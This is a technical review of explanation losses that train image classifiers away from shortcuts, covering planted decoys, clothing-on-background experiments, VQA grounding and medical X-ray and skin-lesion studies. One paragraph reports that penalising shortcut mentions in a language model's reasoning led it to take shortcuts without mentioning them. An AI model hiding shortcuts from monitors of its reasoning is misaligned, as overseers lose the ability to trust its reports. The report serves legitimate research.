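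$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; E(\tau-\varepsilon_k) + 2R_n(\tau+\varepsilon_k) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

$E(s)$ is the lowest error rate of any model whose average explanation loss on new pictures is at most $s$, so the first term is the lowest error rate under a slightly stricter limit. This term rises if the explanation is wrong, for example if a mask covers the fish. $R_n(s)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the models that meet the limit $s$, which measures how well they can fit $n$ labels assigned by coin flips. A useful explanation lowers this complexity by ruling out models that would fit the training labels by chance.

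The margin $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for having only $k$ explanations. Part of it is $\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/2k}$, which for $\delta=0.05$ is about 0.15 with 100 explanations and 0.015 with 10,000. The rest depends on how complicated the constraint is. If the right mask for one picture can't help predict the right mask for another, no number of masks will ensure that the constraint holds on new pictures.

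In simple models, information about the correct gradient can replace many labels. For a linear model with 1,000 inputs spread evenly over a sphere, knowing the direction of the correct gradient to within 0.1 radians cuts the limit on complexity to about a tenth. Achieving the same reduction with labels alone would take about 100 times as many labels.

The result for two-layer ReLU networks has stricter conditions. The gradient must be within $\tau$ of a reference gradient almost everywhere, and the new limit improves on the standard one only if $\tau < 2B/(3m)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $B$ limits the total size of the output weights. With 100 units and $B=10$, $\tau$ must be below about 0.067. An explanation loss checks the gradient only at the training pictures, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradient is close enough to the reference almost everywhere.

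In an experiment with 20 explained examples, the usual method of adding a penalty to the loss also failed to make the gradients of two-layer networks match the reference on new data. Pukdee and colleagues did better by alternating between two models. One stays close to the current predictions while meeting the constraint, and the other learns from the labels and from the first model's predictions on unlabelled data.

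In this theory, the benefit of an explanation shrinks as the number of labels grows. With unlimited labels the complexity terms vanish, and a constraint can only leave the error unchanged or raise it. But the theory assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, where anglers predict fish. People remove a shortcut because anglers may stop predicting fish, and the bound gives no guarantee if that happens. The cubic function meets the gradient constraint on every photograph, with or without an angler, but its score still depends on the angler.

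## Experiments with planted shortcuts

In an ordinary collection of photographs, nobody knows how much a classifier relies on a shortcut such as the anglers. If researchers insert the shortcut themselves, they can also remove it or add it to images of the wrong class and see whether the classifier's predictions change. They then don't need a saliency map to find out whether the network uses the shortcut.

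### The first decoys

Ross and colleagues planted a shortcut in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of every training picture. The shade of the square depended on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9. In the test pictures the shade was random. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy without the squares. With them, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test pictures. When they penalised the input gradient inside a mask covering the squares, test accuracy returned to its level without squares. If the network had still relied on the squares despite a zero slope, as the cubic function can depend on its input, the random shades would have lowered its test accuracy.

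In a second experiment, they joined 30 measurements of tumours to four measurements of iris flowers, so that either set predicted the label. An ordinary network was 92% accurate, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with a penalty for using the flower measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

A third experiment used pictures of 5 by 5 pixels that two rules could classify equally well. One rule was whether the four corners had the same colour, and the other was whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Penalising the network for using the corners made it switch to the top-row rule. This required about 1,000 masks, or 50 if every training batch included masked pictures.

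Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no masks. They trained one network, found where its input gradients were largest, and penalised a second network for having large gradients in the same places. They repeated this with further networks. On the digits, one round was enough to recover the lost accuracy, but by the last round the network used the squares again. A person still has to judge which of the resulting networks uses the right evidence.

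These shortcuts are small, and they are easy to correct because a mask can cover them without covering the real evidence. The gradient penalty alone did much worse in the harder version by Heo and colleagues, where the decoy fills half the picture and swaps sides with the digit at random.

### Clean under one method only

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a convolutional network and several explanation losses. It also measured how much of the grey square each saliency map highlighted. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) then combined the losses. One of its saliency methods, LIME, blanks out random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the classifier's output.

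| | Ordinary training | Penalty on input gradient | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Square highlighted by input gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| by Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| by integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| by LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Each penalty removed nearly all the highlighting of the squares from the map it targeted, but removed less from most of the other maps. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting conclude that the networks still rely partly on the squares. The accuracies suggest that they hardly do, since a network that never saw any squares also scored 98.8%. Some of the remaining highlighting is probably error in the maps. LIME, for example, scores whole groups of pixels at once, so a square can share a score with its surroundings. A second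 map method can help reveal that a network may still rely on the squares, but measuring its accuracy with random squares is a better test of whether it does.

The Grad-CAM penalty did worse on a harder task. With the same squares planted in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for training without squares. The input-gradient penalty closed the whole gap (89.4%), while the Grad-CAM penalty closed about two thirds of it (78.6%).

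### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in the same collection, which allows a direct comparison. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST at random positions, sizes and angles onto small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network has to name the clothing, which belongs to one of ten classes. The shortcut is one of the following:

- *Patch.* A square in the upper left corner has a colour that goes with the class.
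- *Background.* The subject of the photograph goes with the class, so that shirts might mostly appear on ships.
- *Colour.* A colour cast that goes with the class covers the whole picture, including the clothing.

In three versions of the dataset, the shortcut matches the class in 50%, 80% and 95% of the training pictures, respectively (chance would be 10%). Each version has 20,000 training pictures. A fourth version has no shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. The masks are exact outlines of the clothing.

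They took their four losses from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, who had developed them for visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. In the clothing experiment, the losses work like this:

- *Sufficiency.* The network sees a copy of the picture with everything except the clothing replaced by an average background. The loss is the cross-entropy for the correct label.
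- *Uncertainty.* The network sees a copy in which a disc covers the clothing. The loss is the distance between its probabilities and a uniform 10% for every class.
- *Invariance.* The loss is the share of the saliency that lies outside the clothing. If the map adds up to 1 and 0.4 of it is on the background, the loss is 0.4.
- *Alignment.* The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the map and the mask, so it also rewards spreading the saliency evenly over the clothing.

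Sufficiency and uncertainty change the training pictures and don't involve a saliency map. Invariance and alignment are explanation losses on the input gradient. Dembinsky and colleagues added each of the four losses separately to the classification loss, with five weights from 0.05 to 1, and then tried all four together.

### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

The experiments used two test sets. The shortcut predicts the class as well as it did in training in the matched set, but does not predict it in the random set. At the highest shortcut strength, a network that used only the patch would score 95% on the matched set and 10% on the random set, while one that used only the clothing and was right 80% of the time would score 80% on both. The ordinary networks behaved partly like the patch-only network. As the shortcut got stronger, their accuracy rose on the matched set and fell on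 the random set, most steeply for patches and colour.

The losses that change the training pictures raised average accuracy on the random set by up to 4.8 points. The explanation losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the average share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 points. Sufficiency helped most with patches and strong background shortcuts. Uncertainty rarely helped. Without a shortcut in the training pictures, no loss made much difference.

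Many of the corrected networks lost accuracy on the matched set, as expected when a network stops using a cue that still works there. Using all four losses together improved some of the patch results but often reduced accuracy on the matched set further, and the gains from the separate losses were not additive. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each loss alone, so tuning the weights jointly might have given better results. The results for ViT-B/16 were similar, with less room for improvement because it started from a higher accuracy.

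All these gains are somewhat optimistic estimates. For each loss, the reported network is the one whose loss weight gave the highest accuracy on the random test set, and picking the best of five results favours results that were high by chance.

The comparison may also understate what explanation losses can do. Ross and colleagues recommend making the explanation loss about as large as the cross-entropy. Before weighting, the invariance loss ranged from about the size of the cross-entropy to a hundred times smaller, especially for ViT-B/16, and the largest weight was 1. Dembinsky and colleagues answer that small weights already changed the maps and that larger ones added little. But a stronger penalty might still have changed the labels, even if it had little further effect on the maps.

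### The foreground-minus-shortcut measure

Accuracy on the random set can rise because a network uses the shortcut less or because it has become better at recognising clothing. To separate the two, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that contain only one kind of evidence. Foreground-only pictures show the clothing on an average background. Shortcut-only pictures show the coloured patch, the photograph with the clothing's area filled in, or a plain tinted background. The measure is the difference between the two accuracies:

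$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that is right on 60% of the foreground-only pictures and 90% of the shortcut-only pictures has a $\Phi$ of −30 points. If training changes these accuracies to 70% and 50%, $\Phi$ rises to +20. $\Phi$ would also rise to +20 if the accuracies fell to 40% and 20%, but the network would then be worse at recognising clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore report both accuracies alongside $\Phi$.

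The ordinary ResNet18 relied mainly on the patch at every strength, even when the patch matched the class in only half the training pictures. With background and colour shortcuts, it relied mainly on the clothing at the lowest strength and mainly on the shortcut at the highest. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, again for patches and strong background shortcuts. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only pictures, but often lowered it on foreground-only pictures too. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less consistent effects.

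$\Phi$ is biased towards the sufficiency loss, because that loss trains the network on the same kind of picture as the foreground-only test. Some of the gain may come from the network's familiarity with clothing on an average background. The random test set doesn't have this problem, and the sufficiency loss also did best on it, so the shift is probably real even if $\Phi$ is inflated.

### Why colour shortcuts resist masks

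A mask marks where the evidence should come from. It can exclude a patch in the corner, but not a colour cast, which also covers the clothing. Suppose most images of shirts have a red cast. The sufficiency loss trains the network to predict "shirt" from the cut-out shirt alone. The cut-out is still red, so the network can satisfy the loss by using the colour. Invariance and alignment have the same weakness, because a network that takes the colour from the shirt's pixels has all its saliency inside the mask.

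In the experiment, sufficiency was much less reliable for colour than for patches. Invariance and alignment were more competitive for colour, but their gains were still small and irregular.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues had found the same difficulty with coloured digits in *Interpretations are useful* (2019). Each digit had its own colour in the training set, and the colours were inverted in the test set. An ordinary network was 0.2% accurate on the test set, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it classified the digits by colour. Accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and rose to 10.0% with a penalty on a method related to integrated gradients. On digits with grey squares in the corners, networks trained with the same two penalties reached 99.0% and 97.8% accuracy, respectively.

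Rieger and colleagues' own method, CDEP, reached 31.0% accuracy on the coloured digits. CDEP calculates how much a chosen group of pixels contributes to the classifier's output and can penalise that contribution. Rieger and colleagues applied it to single pixels, because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. Instead of a mask, this approach uses a rule about what kind of evidence is allowed. The accuracy is still poor, given that the task becomes easy once the pictures are converted to greyscale. A rule against single pixels would also be harder to justify for photographs in which colour is partly legitimate evidence.

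### Maps that improve more than the network

Dembinsky and colleagues used six methods to make saliency maps for the trained networks. Invariance and alignment moved the most saliency onto the clothing. The improvement was clearest in the input gradient, which the training had targeted, and in two closely related methods. It was weaker and less consistent in the three methods that cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. Sufficiency changed the networks' behaviour most but improved the maps only modestly. Viviano and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between map quality and accuracy in medical images.

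Google described a comparable effect in a language model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A training run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Fidelity followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues ran the pixel-removal test described earlier in steps of 5% and calculated

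$$\text{fidelity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the network still gives its original label after $i$ steps of removing pixels, most salient first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same but with the least salient pixels removed first. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the eleventh a weight of one eighth, so the score depends mainly on the early steps.

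The invariance and alignment losses raised the fidelity of some gradient maps, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. The sufficiency loss often lowered fidelity in ResNet18. With the strongest background shortcut, it improved accuracy on the random set and increased $\Phi$, but fidelity fell for all six map methods. With the strongest patch shortcut, the four losses together improved accuracy, plausibility and reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training increased the maps' focus on the clothing more than the network's reliance on it.

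The score itself may explain part of the drop. If a network relies on a patch that disappears in the first step, a perfect map scores about 5.5. If it relies on a piece of clothing and the label changes only at the fifth step, after a fifth of the picture's pixels have been removed, even a map that ranks the pixels correctly scores only about 2.3. Sufficiency may also contribute, because it trains the network to handle pictures in which an average value replaces many pixels, and the main version of the test removes pixels in the same way. However, a second version that adds noise to the pixels gave similar results.

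Ying and colleagues had argued that a plausible map is a good sign only if it is also faithful. Across 4 million answers, when the map was highly faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time for the most plausible maps and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. For unfaithful maps, plausibility was almost unrelated to correctness. Considering both properties helps to interpret the map for a single answer, but it doesn't identify which network will do well on new data. Accuracy on familiar questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on questions from a different distribution, and adding three measures of whether the network used the right evidence lowered the correlation to 0.852.

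### Random and irrelevant masks

An explanation loss can also improve accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with the mask. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this in visual question answering. They used a benchmark in which common answers differ between training and testing. For yes-or-no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" in testing, so a network that answers from habit does badly. Two existing losses, HINT and SCR, train the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant, and both had raised accuracy considerably. Shrestha and colleagues gave them the wrong regions:

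| Regions marked as relevant | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those people chose | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The opposite of those people chose | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every round | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without either loss, accuracy was 40.1%. No difference within a column was statistically significant, and networks trained on right regions and those trained on wrong regions were both correct or both incorrect on about 90% of the questions.

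Nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to between 65% and 75%. Accuracy hardly improved on questions that need a close look at the picture, such as those about numbers. On the training questions, it fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses disturb training enough to make the network forget which answers are common. They confirmed this with a loss that uses no regions and pushes the score of every answer towards zero. Accuracy reached 48.9% when they applied this loss to only 1% of the training questions.

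Training with the correct regions improved the maps somewhat, but it gave no higher accuracy than training with the wrong regions. With the correct regions, the image region the network was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of correct answers under HINT and 20% under SCR, both higher than with the wrong regions.

Ying and colleagues designed their four losses partly in reply. On computer-generated scenes with exact masks, accuracy on questions from a different distribution rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with all four losses, but fell to 33.3% when the masks were random. When they made the masks random for only one loss at a time, accuracy was 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment, 41.9% for uncertainty and 44.2% for invariance, the last slightly higher than with correct masks. Invariance is the closest of the four to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues,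 and here it seems to have worked as general smoothing. Part of the benefit of the sufficiency loss also came from something other than the masks. Used alone, it reached 40.9% with correct masks and 39.1% when randomly chosen objects were hidden instead.

A second reply is that the data are at fault. Networks for visual question answering (VQA) often receive a list of detected objects instead of the image. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that this list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions they used. For the rest, even a correct mask marked objects that were missing from the list or misidentified in it. Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested on questions from a different distribution whose relevant objects were all in the list. The four losses then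 raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with a rise from 55.9% to 57.6% with the uncorrected training data.

Reich and Schultz tested imprecise regions but not random ones. When they marked objects by position alone, more than half of the marked objects were irrelevant on average, and accuracy was 66.4%. So the quality of the masks mattered, although poor masks still gave over half of the benefit. They found no consistent advantage on a second dataset, which had everyday questions and sparser annotations.

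For planted shortcuts in images, the answer depends on the loss. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues replaced the correct masks with small rectangles at the top or bottom edge of the picture, which touched neither the grey square nor the object. These are the changes in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training:

| Loss | Digits, correct masks | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks |
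|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradient | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +18.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +7.9 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |

The gradient penalty needs masks that show where the shortcut is, but they can be inexact, since masks covering only half of each square still gave a gain of 19.6 points on the digits. CDEP's gain on the digits was almost as large with misplaced masks as with correct ones, so most of it can't come from the information in the masks. CDEP had seemed the most promising loss for coloured digits, but Rieger and colleagues report no control with misplaced masks for that result.

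Dembinsky and colleagues didn't try random masks either, but their pictures without a shortcut provide a partial substitute. If sufficiency worked only by adding variety to the training pictures, it should have raised accuracy on the pictures without a shortcut too, but it made no notable difference there.

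## Experiments on medical images

Doctors often mark where a disease is visible, so some medical collections already contain the masks or boxes that an explanation loss needs. They also contain shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another and uses a different scanner, a network can predict disease from how each hospital's images look. Such a shortcut may fail at a third hospital, so testing the network on images from elsewhere can reveal it.

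### Hospitals and camera views as shortcuts

Viviano and colleagues ran the first thorough test of whether classifiers with better saliency maps also perform better. They trained a ResNet-18 in six ways, with ten random starts for each. They used ordinary training, the adversarial head described earlier, the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, a related penalty called GradMask, their own ActDiff loss, and ordinary training on copies of the images with shuffled backgrounds.

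GradMask penalises the input gradient of the difference between the two raw class scores, $s_0$ for healthy and $s_1$ for diseased:

$$L_{\text{GradMask}} = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial\,|s_0-s_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-r)\Big\rVert_2$$

The mask $r$ is 1 in the region that an expert considers relevant and 0 elsewhere. The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the score difference. With two classes, the gradient of that sum is $1-2p$ times the gradient of the score difference, where $p$ is the probability of disease. This factor is zero at $p=0.5$, so a network can lower the penalty by predicting probabilities near 0.5. GradMask's penalty does not include this factor.

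ActDiff is the simpler alternative to the adversarial head mentioned earlier. It doesn't use a saliency map, but penalises the distance between the late features of the X-ray $x$ and those of its shuffled copy $\tilde x$:

$$L_{\text{ActDiff}} = \lVert a(x)-a(\tilde x)\rVert_2$$

If two features have the values 2 and 5 for the X-ray but 2 and 1 for the copy, the distance is 4. Training then makes the second feature less sensitive to the background.

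Viviano and colleagues began with artificial pictures that show either one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The corners were swapped in the test pictures. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random picture from one class gets a higher score than a random picture from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and the ordinary network scored about 0 because it relied entirely on the box. ActDiff, the adversarial head and the shuffled copies all led the network to count the crosses. The two gradient penalties kept it from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never learned to do the task well. Across these networks, those with saliency maps that overlapped the crosses more also had a higher AUC.

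The results were different for two tasks on chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and the shortcut was which of two collections, PadChest or NIH, an image came from. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest and 90% of those without it came from NIH. The test images had the reverse pattern. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the beam had passed through the chest from the front or from the back. The masks were boxes drawn by radiologists. In either task, a network that used only the shortcut would have a test AUC of 0.10.

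The table gives the test AUC and the overlap between the input gradient map and the mask, which Viviano and colleagues calculated by selecting as many of the most salient pixels as the mask contains:

| Training | Hospital shortcut: AUC | Overlap | View shortcut: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
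| Adversarial head | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With the view shortcut, ActDiff had the highest AUC, but its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than those of the ordinary network. Overlap also fell with integrated gradients, from 0.05 to 0.02, and with occlusion, from 0.08 to 0.04. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. With the hospital shortcut, the shuffled copies gave the highest AUC but did not improve the input gradient maps. Choosing a network by its maps would have meant picking GradMask for pneumonia, although three other methods worked better.

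All the overlaps in the pneumonia task are low. If the boxes filled 10% of the image, pixels chosen at random would score about 0.05. The maps may therefore be too poor to rank the networks.

The extra losses helped little when the data contained no shortcut. ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for the enlarged heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask barely changed AUC, which was 0.94 and 0.75 for the same two tasks, and it improved the score of the saliency maps for the enlarged heart from 0.48 to 0.55.

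Viviano and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two things a mask can't prevent. First, a shortcut may also be present inside the mask. In their data, the average X-rays for the two views differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so a network can recognise the view from the lungs alone. Second, filters that a network learns inside the mask can also respond to similar features outside it, which then appear on the map. This would explain why networks trained on shuffled copies of the artificial pictures counted the crosses correctly but still highlighted the box, which they had never seen in training.

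### How far the result can be trusted

Results in an appendix to the same study make it less clear why ActDiff worked. Viviano and colleagues suspected that its explanation weight had been too high for the data without a shortcut, so they repeated the search for settings and allowed much smaller weights. For pneumonia with the view shortcut, the selected weight was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. At that weight, even a distance of 100 between the two sets of features would add less than a ten-billionth to the loss. A term that small can hardly have changed the network's weights, although Viviano and colleagues suggest that the penalty is powerful even at a tiny weight because the boxes are small.

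Something other than the penalty probably raised the AUC in the ActDiff runs. One candidate is the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training, although the search for the ordinary network covered the same range. Another is batch normalisation, a step in every ResNet that rescales features using running averages collected during training. ActDiff also passes the shuffled copies through the network, which could alter those averages even with a weight of zero. This is a guess, and a run with the weight set to exactly zero would test it. Whatever the cause, the AUC rose without better maps, so the result still shows that performance can improve when the maps don't. But it is weak evidence that the ActDiff penalty itself improves performance.

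The comparison also did not test the penalty of Ross and colleagues fairly. The search covered only weights between 0.0001 and 10 and selected 0.0001 with both shortcuts, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. The penalty's poor results are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at weights that high.

Viviano and colleagues chose all these settings using validation X-rays in which the shortcut predicted the wrong label, as it did in the test. When they instead gave the validation images the same shortcut as the training images and set the explanation weights to 1, the pneumonia networks had test AUCs between 0.33 and 0.43, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. The ordinary network's validation AUC was 0.92, so validation gave no sign of the failure. With the hospital shortcut, GradMask and shuffled copies still helped somewhat. AUC was 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.74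 for GradMask and 0.78 for shuffled copies. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on data from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

They also state that their samples were small, that the shifts between training and test data were large, and that they studied only medical images. Methods that don't rely on masks might show a closer link between maps and performance.

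### Fourteen abnormalities in one collection

Faruqui and Dubey tested their outside-the-box penalty on a larger scale in *Learning from the Right Regions*. They used 15,000 chest X-rays from the VinDr-CXR collection, including 1,500 for testing, and trained each of four networks to detect 14 abnormalities at once. The table shows the share of Grad-CAM saliency inside the boxes at three explanation weights. Micro-F1 combines precision (how many of the reported abnormalities are real) and recall (how many of the real ones the network reports) over all 14 abnormalities.

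| Network | Share inside, weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Micro-F1, weight 0 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The saliency maps changed far more than the predicted labels did. For EfficientNet-B1, the share of saliency inside the boxes more than quadrupled, while micro-F1 rose by 0.002. In three of the networks, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 produced 74% to 85% of the total gain in this share. In ViT-B/32, the share fluctuated and was lower at a weight of 1 than at 0.1. At the highest weight, this network also produced more false positives, and its precision fell from 0.675 to 0.561.

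The largest gain in micro-F1, 0.037 for ViT-B/16, is hard to interpret because Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once. Within a network, micro-F1 varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between non-zero weights on the explanation loss, so chance could account for much of the gain. Accuracy over whole images is even less informative. Of the 1,500 test images, 1,060 show none of the abnormalities, so a network that never predicted an abnormality would get 70.7% of the images completely right. ViT-B/16 got 71.5% without the explanation loss and 73.6% with it.

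Increasing the saliency inside the boxes didn't always mean that more of the abnormalities were found. Faruqui and Dubey counted a box as found if at least 1% of its pixels were bright. For ViT-B/16, the proportion of boxes found rose only from 0.539 to 0.548. In one example from Swin-B, saliency for an enlarged heart spread onto the black border, which contains no evidence because it only fills out the image to a square.

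Faruqui and Dubey write that better alignment of the maps doesn't establish that they are faithful. They trained and measured the maps with Grad-CAM alone, and penalties on planted shortcuts often improved the targeted map more than other maps. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. Any shortcut in the collection would work equally well in the test, so one would expect steady performance whether the network had switched to better evidence or had only changed its map.

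In their earlier study, which used a separate network for each disease, they also found better maps at comparable accuracy. Hundal and colleagues similarly concluded that CAMAL mainly improved the maps, with smaller performance gains that depended on the task.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Skin-lesion photographs have been a standard test since Rieger and colleagues used them in *Interpretations are useful*. Their dataset had 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant lesions. As in the data of Heo and colleagues, only benign lesions had coloured patches beside them, so a classifier could use the patches as a shortcut.

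They made the masks automatically. A program divided each photograph into regions of similar colour and marked those whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. This costs almost nothing, but the rule would need changing for darker skin. They then trained only the last layers of a VGG16 and tested it on lesions with no patch:

| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
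| Ordinary, leaving out all photographs with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP, Rieger and colleagues' penalty on the contribution of the patch, did best, but discarding the photographs with patches worked nearly as well and needs no explanation loss. The gradient penalty did badly, partly because it needed so much memory that they could only use small batches and try few settings. In later experiments by Heo and colleagues, the gradient penalty improved accuracy on the group of lesions that the classifier got wrong most often.

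The most dangerous error is missing a cancer that has a patch beside it. The collection has no photographs of cancers with patches, so neither this test nor an ordinary test set can measure this error. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) instead adds patches to photographs and records how the output changes. In all four networks tested, the patches had the largest effect after training on data with the shortcut. They had little effect on networks trained on lesions without patches.

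Performance and maps also did not improve together in a small study, *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (Donde, 2026). Fine-tuning a network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and cut-out lesions raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.780, but the number of Grad-CAM maps that missed the lesion stayed at 17 out of 40. Two other methods showed better focus, and Donde concludes that focus and performance are linked. One person judged all the maps by eye, and two other mixtures lowered F1, so the study is weak evidence for or against a link.

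### Penalising a concept instead of a region

A mask can't isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image, as the experiments with colour casts showed. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, describe the shortcut by a direction in the network's feature space. Somebody only has to say which images contain it. The direction $h$ runs from the average features of the images without the shortcut to the average features of those with it. The loss penalises the effect on the output $f$ of moving the features $a$ in that direction:

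$$L = \big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2$$

Suppose there are two features, the gradient is (2, −1) and $h$ is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.4 and the loss is 0.16. Changing the gradient to (2, −1.5) reduces the loss to zero without changing the network's sensitivity to the first feature, so the network doesn't have to become flat everywhere. The layers that compute the features stay frozen, because otherwise the direction $h$ would change during training. These frozen layers still carry information about the shortcut, and only the later layers learn to ignore it.

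The direction has to be accurate. When Dreyer and colleagues inserted shortcuts themselves and measured how the features moved, the difference between the two groups' averages had a cosine of over 0.9 with the true direction. The weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the two groups of images, a common alternative, had a cosine of less than 0.6. These weights can be inaccurate because the direction that best separates two groups need not run from one to the other.

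They tested two shortcuts that cover the whole image. In X-rays of hands, where the task is to estimate the age of the bones, they brightened images from one age group. In skin-lesion photographs, they hid a message in the last bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. The table shows accuracy when every test image contains the shortcut:

| Network | Hands: ordinary | Gradient penalty | Concept penalty | Skin: ordinary | Gradient penalty | Concept penalty |
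|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 46.3% | 47.9% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3% | 49.6% | 70.3% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 75.6% |

In these experiments, the mask for the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues had to cover the entire image, which turns the penalty into general smoothing. The concept penalty worked much better and added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for the gradient penalty. The networks' predictions changed, which is stronger evidence than an improved saliency map.

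The drawback is that useful features may lie partly in the same direction. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls this "collateral damage". EfficientNet-B0, for example, fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on skin photographs without the hidden message. Real shortcuts may be harder to separate from the evidence than planted ones. The same paper lists plasters near benign lesions, rulers and pen marks beside malignant ones, and pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied the concept penalty to real plasters, rulers and pen marks, and the direction based on averages again reduced the networks' sensitivity to them most.

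### Images from other hospitals

A classifier's performance on held-out images from its training source is a poor guide to its performance on images from other sources. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained to detect tuberculosis was almost perfect on held-out X-rays from its training source but much worse on two outside collections. Few studies of explanation losses test on images from outside sources, but two studies of related methods do.

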